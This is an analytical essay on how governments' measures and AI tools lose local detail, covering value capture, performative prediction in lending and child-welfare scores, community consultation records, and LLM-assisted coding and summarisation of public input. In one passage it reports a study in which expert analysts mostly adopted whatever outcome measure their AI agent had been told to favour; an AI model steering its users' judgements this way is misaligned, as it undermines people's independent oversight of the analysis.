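People can use a measure without being captured by it. Somebody who wants to be healthier might aim for a daily number of steps, ask herself after a few months whether she feels better, and choose another goal if she doesn't. She still judges the step goal by her own idea of health. In what Nguyen calls application capture, she would still say she cared about health but would judge each week by the step count. Asking officials what they value is therefore a poor way to detect capture, since the councillors would sincerely answer that they valued warmth. It is more revealing to ask when they last checked the measure against the aim, and whether they changed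 anything as a result.

Nguyen's main example is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Schools that ignored the ranking lost applicants and donations, so administrators had to pursue a higher rank whatever they believed. Nguyen sees value capture more clearly in the students, many of whom came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

His example of captured governments is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and cared deeply about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. But a minister can boast about a rise in the rankings at the next election, so governments may have been responding to an incentive, as the law schools were. The economist Mahbub ul Haq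 launched the index to draw attention away from national income, an even narrower measure of how people live.

Experiments on business managers give more direct evidence. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), writing in *The Accounting Review*, found surrogation in two experiments, and less of it when managers' pay depended on several measures instead of one. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found less of it among managers who had helped choose the strategy. In an experiment described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, letting managers revise their measures also reduced it. These experiments did not study government officials, but the results fit Nguyen's view that the danger lies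 in adopting a measure without altering it.

### Why officials prefer numbers

Large institutions have to pass information between people who know little about each other's circumstances. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how large one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres together.

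People who help write a measure still face this pressure. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. He wanted the university to hire creative people with varied intellectual interests. But the group needed demands that administrators would understand and that later representatives could track for years, so it settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Residents allowed to choose their council's winter targets might also settle on a target for boilers.

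Another reason for preferring numbers, according to Porter, is that outsiders do not trust officials. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* follows the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. From about 1940, utility companies and railways attacked its figures, and standard cost-benefit methods let officials show that they were choosing projects fairly. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, Porter (2007) notes that engineers used this kind of analysis before economists did.

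In Porter and Florin's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that many of these experts disliked rigid rules and, had nobody criticised them, would have made adjustments and exceptions with a clear conscience. The Corps' work also still relied on judgement. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the Corps had to look impartial while respecting the habits of Congress.

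The officials Nguyen describes have forgotten what the number leaves out, while those Porter describes remember it but cannot safely act on it, so the two problems need different remedies. If the councillors have forgotten about warmth, reading the home visitor's notes once a year might remind them. If they are afraid of being accused of favouritism, the notes will change nothing until somebody lets them depart from the target and defends them when they do.

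Some officials avoid both problems. Allegheny County's child-welfare score predicts outcomes two years ahead. Workers there saw the score every day but kept their own aim. *AI Mismatches* (2025) reports that they concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

### What would stay hidden without a measure

Officials who rely on judgement can neglect people without anyone noticing. The review of Porter's book blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds. In France, only a table of tax rates showed how unequally the land tax fell on landowners in the same department.

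Porter himself warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is needy. Even without ill will, these officials may respond to the suffering of people close to them and overlook people they see as different. A fixed rule offers some protection to a claimant whom an official dislikes.

This is a strong objection to replacing measures with judgement, but Nguyen does not propose that. He accepts that some goals, such as raising vaccination rates or cutting carbon emissions, are worth pursuing through one shared target, despite the loss of detail. He wants what he calls value federalism, in which people set some values nationally, some locally and some for themselves. Indonesia could do this for poverty by using a national measure to divide money between districts and letting villagers decide who counts as poor.

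The objection also shows that a number can be useful as evidence without being the goal. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) points out that the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, while hospitals track deaths, readmissions and length of stay. Those figures omit much of what patients care about. But someone has to count deaths to notice that too many patients are dying on one ward, and a manager who treats the count as a reason to visit the ward is still using it as evidence.

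### Predictions that produce their own evidence

Checking a measure against the aim is harder when officials' decisions affect the data they use for the check. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the prediction, although the paper treats gaming as a special case.

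They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the population that results from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, *Z* for one person's recorded facts and outcome, ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E for the average. *D*(θ) is the population after people act on the model. In ordinary machine learning the population is fixed, so developers can reduce the error only by predicting better. When the model's use changes the population, they can also reduce the error by making people's lives more predictable.

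Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for borrowers. Suppose that at a standard interest rate, 70% of borrowers in one group and 30% in another group of the same size would fall behind on their payments. The lender now sets rates by predicted risk. For every 10 points of predicted risk above 50%, the higher rate causes another 2% of the group to fall behind. For every 10 points below 50%, the lower rate keeps 2% of the group from falling behind.

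A model trained on the old data predicts 70% and 30%, and the results are 74% and 26%. The lender keeps retraining the model on the new results until its predictions settle at 75% and 25%. The predictions now match the results exactly, so further retraining would change nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no fault, although the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50.

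The lender could reduce the average squared error further by exaggerating. If the model predicted 83% and 17%, about 77% and 23% would fall behind. The predictions would be off by 6 or 7 points, but the outcomes would be more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the general point that choosing a rule only for accuracy ignores whether the outcomes are good.

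A model can also look better because it has done harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that decides to give radiotherapy only to the patients who a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates long survivors from short ones better than before.

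The same thing could happen in a job centre. Suppose it trains 200 unemployed people, 100 with steady work histories and 100 with gaps in theirs. Training raises the number who find work from 60 to 70 in the steady group and from 25 to 50 in the other. A model fitted to these results predicts a 70% chance of work for people in the steady group and 50% for the rest. The centre then has to cut its training places by half. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen person who found work above a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half.

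| Who gets training | Steady group in work | Group with gaps in work | Total in work | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 60% |
| Only those likeliest to find work | 70 | 25 | 95 | 73% |
| Only those least likely to find work | 60 | 50 | 110 | 55% |

If the centre trains the people with the best prospects, 25 fewer people find work and the model's score rises from 60% to 73%. If it trains those with the worst prospects, only 10 fewer find work, but the score falls to 55%. A manager who monitored only the score would choose the worse policy. The centre would learn more by counting how many people found work and comparing that number with the count at a similar office that did not use the model.

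### Predicting what the agency itself will do

Allegheny's score, which predicts the county's own removals, is especially vulnerable to this kind of feedback. If a high score leads to an investigation and then a removal, the removal will count as a correct prediction. If the investigation instead leads to help that keeps the family together, the score will look wrong even though it helped prevent a removal.

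The size of the feedback is hard to estimate. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, studied a county where 3% of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days, so most investigations did not quickly confirm a high score. The tool's screen also showed workers the share of children removed at each score level, which might influence their removal decisions.

A score built from old records can reflect which families an agency looked at in the past. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit by the organisation Eticas of another child-protection model. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. The auditors accepted that some of this may reflect real risk that runs in families. But they also saw a feedback loop, in which one child's contact with the agency,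 justified or not, raises the predicted risk for the rest of the family.

Analysts can sometimes correct for the effect of past decisions. Hotline workers need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. If a model learns from every past case, families whom an investigation helped will look low-risk, and the county may stop investigating families like them. Analysts can train the model only on cases that nobody investigated, but this works only if the recorded facts capture everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. That is doubtful for a hotline, because workers also act on what the caller said.

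Governments may increasingly ask language models to build such tools. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether the models' answers deal with the problem. The study gave 11 models invented hotline records based on Allegheny's, along with health and employment data, and asked for code to predict risk. Without further guidance, six older models dealt with the effect of past decisions in none of their 169 usable child-welfare answers, while five newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 34 of 150.

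The newer models often recognised the problem but did not fix it. In 86 of the 150 answers, they mentioned in the explanation that screening affects outcomes but wrote code that ignored this, though 63 of those 86 answers warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. When given a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 answers across the three settings.

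The models therefore had the skill but lacked the context. An official who knows how the hotline works could supply it, but only if they knew that it mattered. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

### Objections to having a system at all

An agency that consults the public also decides what to record about the consultation. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about Allegheny's score, facial recognition in Detroit and the rules on police surveillance in Oakland. Most were official contracts, evaluations, policies and laws. They used critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording and arrangement of a text as evidence of who holds power. They coded each document under five headings and illustrate these with a passage from a 2019 Allegheny question-and-answer sheet. The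 passage calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six project meetings.

| Coding category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the Allegheny passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents are quoted, paraphrased, counted or missing | The county speaks, and no family does |
| Input language | The words used for what residents contributed | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
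| Decision language | The reasons given for decisions | None here, and accuracy elsewhere in the sheet |
| Structural position | Where residents' views appear | Engagement has a prominent place, without its content |
| Absence markers | What residents said elsewhere that the document omits | What anybody said at the meetings |

The outside stakeholders named in a separate evaluation of the Allegheny project included agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in any of the documents that families took part. Presenters at community meetings explained that the tool would use only data the county already held. An ethical review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate predictor. Earlier research had recorded families' objection that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey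 and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection, even to reject it.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending it in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered that crime victims wanted every available tool. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena read the record as reducing an argument that the system should not exist to "opposition", a preference for the council to weigh against others.

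This pattern has been called the legibility trap. Agencies can account only for participation they have documented. They choose the categories before anybody speaks, and a demand to abandon the system fits none of those categories.

The documents support only the claim that Allegheny's published records described engagement without reporting the families' most basic objection. They cannot show that officials failed to understand it. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the report on the tool's development, also co-wrote the research that recorded the objection, so at least one of the tool's designers knew about it and helped to publish it.

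The Detroit evidence is weaker, because Pandey and Saxena's source for the council vote is a report by the radio station WDET that quotes Petty's objection directly. The council may have understood her and disagreed. The opposition also had some effect. In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, though it lets the police decide what counts as an emergency exception.

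There are also reasons to doubt the method. Pandey and Saxena say they included one community document for each case, but their published list has none for Allegheny. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed. Many of their disagreements concerned absence markers, the category their argument depends on most. All three places also went ahead with some surveillance or scoring technology, so the study does not include a city that dropped its plans when residents objected.

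Several other explanations fit the same documents. A question-and-answer sheet is meant to explain a tool, and its author may never have thought to report criticism in it. Officials may have deliberately left out an embarrassing objection. Or the county may have settled the matter when it invited bids for the tool in 2014, leaving later meetings to discuss only how to use it. Britain's water consultation also gives reason to doubt that a missing category is the whole problem. Staff there counted the demands for nationalisation even though the form didn't offer it as an option, but nationalisation still didn't get onto the agenda.

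Recordings of the meetings would help distinguish between these explanations. If residents demanded that the county abandon the score and the note-taker wrote "concerns about data", putting the comment into a category hid the demand. If the notes contain the demand but the published summary omits it, somebody removed it later. If officials received the demand in full and went ahead anyway, a better form would not have changed their decision.

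## Could AI preserve local detail that older bureaucracies had to discard?

If Allegheny County had recordings of its community meetings, a language model could transcribe them, find the objections to the risk score and show officials the words people used. A clerk could do this, but it would take weeks. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could free large organisations from this limit.

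*Culture in the Code* (2026) distinguishes between thin description, which gives facts or figures without context, and thick description, which adds the context that gives a fact its meaning. It retells the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of an eyelid that closes for an instant. A thin description records a muscle contraction, while a thick one explains whether it was a twitch, a wink or somebody making fun of a wink. The distinction also applies to trade. Trobriand Islanders once crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of goods and prices would make these voyages look pointless, but the objects gave their owners status.

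Until recently, only people could write or interpret thick descriptions. Social scientists convert them into thin ones by coding, which means defining a feature in words and scoring each text for it, perhaps from 0 to 3. An expert usually has to design a new coding scheme for every study. Kommers and colleagues propose that a model write and apply a scheme suited to the case, while trained people code some of the same texts as a check.

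The council with the boiler register chose its categories before anyone filled in a form. If it collected letters instead, it could sort them by heating problems one year and by risk of falling the next, and the widower's letter could count in both. If the categories turned out badly, officials could sort the letters again, which they cannot do with forms that recorded only the boiler's age.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) shows how AI could preserve local detail. In December 2025, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 70 languages and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would allow them to do, some said they wanted more time with their families. A tick-box survey would probably have recorded only the first answer.

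But Claude then put each person's main wish into one of nine categories, so someone with two equally strong wishes was counted under only one. Everyone interviewed also had a Claude account. Categories found in data depend on who is in the data, so re-sorting the interviews would not reveal what people who avoid AI want.

### Refugees' needs and ethnographers' notes

Researchers have tested parts of the proposal. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, asked models to identify the main unmet need in 150 answers from a refugee camp. The answers were synthetic, because the researchers thought it wrong to use real refugees' interviews for this purpose, and many expressed the need indirectly. Two experienced people sorted the answers into nine categories, including food, physical safety, discrimination and "other",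 and a third settled their disagreements. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two people disagreed on 5.3% of the answers, which gave an alpha of 0.938. Of 46 model configurations, 32 reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding, and the best scored 0.922. When the better models chose the wrong category, they usually picked another need the speaker also stressed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.606 when it answered at once and 0.815 when it could reason first.

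Given a good list of categories, the best models sort almost as reliably as experienced people. But people wrote this list, and the models varied in how well they recognised needs outside it. They also varied in recognising discrimination, which matters because sending a clinic more medicine will not help a refugee it turns away for her ethnicity. The study comes from KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding in its own software, though it published the results for every model, including the poor ones.

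Models had more trouble with thick description itself. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures and asked which of a long list of features each ritual had. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models did fairly well on singing, dancing and the purpose of a ritual, which the texts usually state. They did badly on participants' discomfort or excitement, which a reader has to infer.

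Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation, because a single expert coded most of the features. But two human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether people sang in unison, and the best model still scored only 0.75 on that question. These were 2025 models, some of them very small, so current ones might do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies and did well on refugees' needs but poorly on rituals, which suggests that a model that can identify a short list of needs may still fail on harder material.

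An average score can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded the interviews, separating concrete ambitions, such as a child becoming a doctor, from less tangible hopes, such as living with dignity. When language models did the coding, their mistakes varied with the speaker's characteristics, so comparing groups of parents would partly have measured those mistakes. Small models trained on the sociologists' coding were more accurate and less biased. The language models in this study are long out of date, but an agency would still need some expert coding to find out whether a newer model has the same fault.

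### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against colleagues who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy. He replied that the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who has heard of a half-empty vessel. Much of it is out of date within hours or hard to put into words. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* quotes his description of it as knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, guided by prices that summarise what everyone else knows.

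Scott's idea of local knowledge overlaps with Hayek's, but Scott drew different conclusions. He was an anarchist, as Henry Farrell notes in *High Modernism made our world*, and he thought large markets simplify local life much as states do. He was also more interested than Hayek in skill. A farmer who has worked the same land for thirty years can more easily show someone how to farm it than explain how.

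In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI makes much of this knowledge transferable. A shopkeeper once knew which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, and now Walmart's headquarters can find out from sales data. AI can also learn some skills from recordings of experts at work.

They model an organisation with *N* local managers and a headquarters that can process information about *K* of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If local knowledge can be transferred, central control is more efficient whenever

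λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 11 managers and α at 0.5, the model favours central control only if λ exceeds 3.52 when headquarters can process information about just five managers. If headquarters can process information about all 11, the threshold falls to 1.6. AI that lets headquarters process more information therefore strengthens the case for central control. However, if managers cannot pass on what they know, the model favours local control.

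The formula cannot settle the argument with Hayek, because it assumes the point in dispute. It also measures what an organisation produces, which may differ from what residents need. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in rare cases and in reading faces and voices, though they expect that advantage to shrink. They add that information could also flow from headquarters to local staff. A home visitor who could search the council's whole archive might make better decisions herself.

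Some local knowledge is easy to record once somebody thinks of it. A water sensor could show which field floods first, and meter readings could show that a widower uses hardly any gas. But his loose stair carpet isn't in any file, and he may be too ashamed to write that he can't pay his bill. A home visitor knows about both because she has been inside his house.

### What a summary loses

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. All of them produce summaries that are useful but lossy, meaning that nobody can recover from them everything that went in. A price summarises countless facts about supply and demand. Central banks summarised the economy in a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 financial crisis was building. A language model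 similarly compresses its training text and tends to be most accurate about situations that are common in that text. More hopefully, Farrell and colleagues suggest that several models with different perspectives could debate a problem and reveal gaps in what experts know.

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI will discard detail as the old forms did, so what matters is which detail it discards and who loses by it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poor until it only just qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to find it even harder to describe what a language model has left out, whereas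 anyone can read a blank form and see which questions are missing.

They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that AI finds broad patterns in public comments but tends to miss rare, unexpected points, which are often the reason for consulting people. He may be too pessimistic about points that few respondents raise but that are put in ordinary language. Few people mentioned the flood path in the valley, but a model that processes each person's letter separately should correctly interpret a sentence about water running down a farm track. In Scotland, reviewers thought that Consult's first list had included most of the points missing from the final one. Berliner's warning seems more likely to hold for people whose way of speaking is rare in the training text, as may be the case for Rohingya parents.

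Officials still have to decide whom to help, however well a model reads people's requests. If 150 people ask for help and the council can afford to help 100, it must refuse 50. A model can describe one woman's damp bedroom and another's fear of falling on dark stairs, but the descriptions don't determine whose need is greater. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." Kommers and colleagues accept the related point that what matters to people is a separate question from how much it matters.

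Fuller records could still help the council choose cheaper or more suitable support, such as a handrail instead of a boiler. But tailored decisions are harder to challenge. Under a fixed rule, someone the council refuses can point to a neighbour with the same boiler who got a grant.

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) accept that machine learning discards less information than older bureaucracies did, as when Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 small communities of taste. But they see a general problem with high-tech modernism, their term for using machine learning to organise society. People can object to a category only if they know about it. American lenders once refused loans across whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone could see this on a map. A lender that scores each person on signals such as their phone's battery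 level may treat the same people badly without giving them a shared grievance. Caste associations in Bengal could petition the census commissioner because he published the ranks, but people whom software groups for a single decision may never learn that the group exists.

The schemes that Kommers and colleagues propose would have an advantage here, because they would be written in words that officials could publish. Without a written description, even the officials may not understand the categories. In the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier warn that software now both creates the simplified picture and acts on it, so the person in charge may be unable to read it. They go too far in arguing that rigid systems are bound to fail, since vaccination registers are rigid and work well. They also hope for tools that would let people deal with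 institutions in ordinary language. The woman with two electric heaters could then explain her situation instead of having a clerk record the wrong boiler.

### The danger of success

Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could do harm if it succeeds, because a government that understands people's lives well enough to help them can also use that understanding against them. Farrell and Shalizi imagine a model combining paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington. This could improve services, but it could also threaten some freedoms that depend on the state being unable to combine all its information.

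Suppose the widower writes that he gets by because his nephew sleeps on the sofa and gives him cash. The heating team learns that he has company at night. If the benefits office can search the same letters, it learns about an undeclared lodger. It could not have learned this from the boiler register, which had no space to record the nephew. Such obscurity is not always worth protecting, because it also shelters landlords who exploit their tenants, but the widower wrote to ask for heating.

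Farrell and Shalizi doubt that such a system would capture everything. They call it a "cockeyed synopticon" because it gathers information from everywhere but gives a distorted view, since every piece is already a simplification. They also cite research arguing that authoritarian governments have trouble using AI to predict unrest, because repression stops people from showing the behaviour the AI would need to learn from. A council could have the same trouble on a small scale if the widower lost his benefit because of his letter and his neighbours then disclosed less in theirs.

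Kommers and colleagues respond to the objection that powerful institutions would probably misuse such tools by saying that the technology must exist before political solutions can. This answer is weak because a council can search its letters as soon as it has the software, while rules about who may search them usually take longer.

### What a trial could settle

How much a council should know about its residents is a question of values, and no trial can answer it. But much of the disagreement concerns where detail gets lost, which researchers could measure. Suppose residents tell the council about a share *w* of their needs, the model recognises a share *r* of those, and officials act on a share *a* of the needs it recognises. Then

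share of needs acted on = *w* × *r* × *a*

If *w* is 50%, *r* is 90% and *a* is 60%, the council acts on 27% of needs. A perfect model would raise this only to 30%, whereas hearing about 75% of needs would raise it to about 40%.

A council could estimate these shares by dividing its wards at random into three groups. In the first, residents would fill in the usual form. In the second, they would write or phone in their own words, and a model would create the categories. In the third, home visitors would talk to residents, and the model would read the visitors' notes. Before the trial began, independent interviewers would spend time with a random sample of households in every ward, including people who never contact the council, and list their needs.

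If Berliner is right, *r* will be much lower for unusual needs than for common ones. If Hayek and Scott are right, the model will miss many needs that the visitors find, even when it reads every letter correctly. If officials learn of the needs and still do not act, reading the letters better will not help. The trial should run for several winters, because residents may write frankly in the first winter and stop doing so once they learn who else reads their letters.

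## Which technical choices keep minority needs and local detail in view?

The main thing a council's software engineers control is *r*, the share of reported needs that the system recognises. They cannot make residents write frankly or officials act, but several design choices affect *r*.

### Watching "other"

The easiest choice is to keep a residual category for answers that fit no listed theme, and to revise the list when that category grows. Officials save the model's full list of themes before anyone shortens it. As responses arrive, they read a random sample from each batch and mark every answer whose point is missing from the working list. If the share of marked answers rises, they compare those answers with the saved list, restore the themes that fit, write new ones where none does, and map the responses to themes again.

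This would probably have worked in Scotland, where reviewers thought the long list covered most of the answers they marked "Other". People have to do the marking, because Consult hardly ever used the label. Makinson and colleagues suggest mapping a small sample before officials sign off the themes. The sample would also expose themes that the software keeps misreading, such as the two that swapped places at the top of one Scottish ranking.

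Checking 400 answers takes about two and a half hours at the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds an answer. In a sample of that size, a true share of 5% would usually show up as 4 to 6%, so a jump to Scotland's 14% would be obvious. Rerunning the mapping takes little work, but editing the list is hard, and the Scottish officials found each round of changes as hard as the last.

A national figure can also hide a local rise. If the list had no theme for the flood path, the "other" category would barely grow nationally but would grow sharply in the valley.

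### Summarising the valley first

An official who summarises each place separately will find the farm track at the top of the valley's list, but it is difficult to keep it there when somebody combines the lists.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) propose a layered process for large discussions. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. A language model would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at each level to see more easily where a point had dropped out. The proposal is untested, and the experiments behind it used groups of about five.

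The seating would matter a great deal. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 residents live in the valley and 15 of them mention the track. If the organisers seat people at random, only about one of the 100 tables will have two or more of those 15, so the track will almost never count as common ground. If neighbours sit together, they fill two tables and the track comes first in both tables' statements. But their cluster has eight other tables, and the model again looks for what the tables share.

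A summary made in stages has to carry forward exceptions as well as points of agreement. Officials could let each place keep three points that no later stage may delete. With 300 places, that makes 900 points, far too many for a minister to deal with, so somebody must send each one to an office that can, such as the county's highway engineers.

Grouping responses by place can also hide needs that people share across areas. Deaf residents, for example, may live in every ward and share a problem with the emergency phone line. Officials can summarise the same responses by disability, age or tenancy, but each split makes the groups smaller, so chance has more influence on which problems look common.

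### Linking claims to statements

A summary can also contain points that nobody made. If every claim links to the responses behind it, an official who doubts that "residents want a new bridge" can read them to check.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) turns such links into a score. GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from responses that had support across demographic groups. The researchers then scored each clause by multiplying how strongly it implied one of those responses by the response's level of agreement in the group that liked it least. If the first number is 0.9 and the second is 60%, the score is 0.54. A clause unconnected to any response scores close to zero.

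Links expose what a summary has added, but not what it has left out. To find omissions, officials have to start from the original statements and look for those the summary covers worst. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, give a formula for cases where people have voted on each other's opinions and somebody has selected a few to represent the rest:

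coverage gap = max over unselected opinions *o* of [min over selected opinions *s* of *d*(*o*, *s*)]

Here *d* is the share of participants who voted differently on the two opinions. Suppose 100 people voted, and 40 of them voted differently on the farm-track opinion and the selected opinion closest to it. The distance between the two is then 0.40. If no other omitted opinion is further from the selection, the coverage gap is also 0.40, and the farm-track opinion is the first thing an official should read.

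Letters don't come with votes, so a model would have to rate how well the summary covers each one. Even rough ratings, like those from the model trained for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, are useful for deciding which letters to read, though many of the worst-covered letters will be jokes, abuse or complaints about something else.

Officials also need a random sample, because the model may misunderstand a letter and wrongly count it as covered. The random sample also gives a fair estimate of how often the summary fails, which letters chosen for poor coverage cannot. Comparing 100 random letters and the 100 worst-covered ones with the summary would take less than seven hours if each takes two minutes. Software could also help officials spot failures. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had an AI model's criticisms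 to work from.

### Agreement across groups: Polis

The safeguards so far check a summary after a model has written it. Designers can also change the rule for ranking opinions.

On Polis, the platform used in Taiwan, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. Nobody votes on everything, partly because new statements keep arriving. Once the software has grouped people who vote alike, it shows how much support each statement has in each group, as *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes. It also calculates a measure called group-informed consensus:

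score = ∏ (1 + agree votes in group *g*) / (2 + all votes in group *g*)

The symbol ∏ means that Polis multiplies the results for all the groups. Each fraction estimates the group's level of agreement, and the added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 100%. Here are two statements in a conversation with two groups:

| Statement | Larger group (98 votes) | Smaller group (18 votes) | Agreement overall | Score |
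|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 agree, estimate 0.90 | 3 agree, estimate 0.20 | 79% | 0.18 |
| Y | 69 agree, estimate 0.70 | 13 agree, estimate 0.70 | 71% | 0.49 |

Polis can rank statements differently from a simple count of votes, because a statement that one group dislikes cannot score well, however popular it is with the other group.

This protects a minority from having the majority's view presented as everyone's, but it doesn't bring the minority's needs to the top. People outside the valley have never seen the farm track, so they would sensibly pass, and a pass counts as a vote without agreement. If the 150 supporters were spread evenly over two large groups, each group's estimate would be about 0.015 and the combined score about 0.0002. An official looking for local needs should therefore ignore the combined score and read the figures for each group, and preferably for each place.

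The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes how moderators' decisions and the chosen number of clusters also affect the result.

In December 2024 the Taiwanese project vTaiwan used Polis to prepare for a workshop on regulating AI. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online, the software found five opinion groups, and the results guided a discussion among 44 people in Taipei. With about 21 people in the average group, a few more voters could have noticeably changed the estimates of that group's opinions, which matters less when people use the results to start a discussion rather than to settle it.

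### Owing each group a statement

Polis chooses among statements that participants wrote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write new statements, and aims for a short list that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

The statements work like seats on a committee. With *n* people and *k* statements, the method assigns each person to one statement, so that each statement represents about *n*/*k* people. It guarantees that no group of *n*/*k* or more people would all give the same possible statement a certain rating or better while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

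With 1,000 people and five statements, *n*/*k* is 200. If 200 people would all rate a statement about bus fares as excellent, the list must give at least one of them a statement they like at least as much. A group of 150 gets this guarantee only if the list has at least seven statements, since 1,000/7 is about 143. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because everyone else in the group can still be left with a statement they like less.

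In a national consultation with 10,000 responses, the 150 people who mentioned the farm track would have no claim to a statement on the list until it reached 67 statements. If the 200 valley residents had their own list of five, a group would need only 40 people to claim one. Summarising by place first would therefore help the valley more than a better national rule would.

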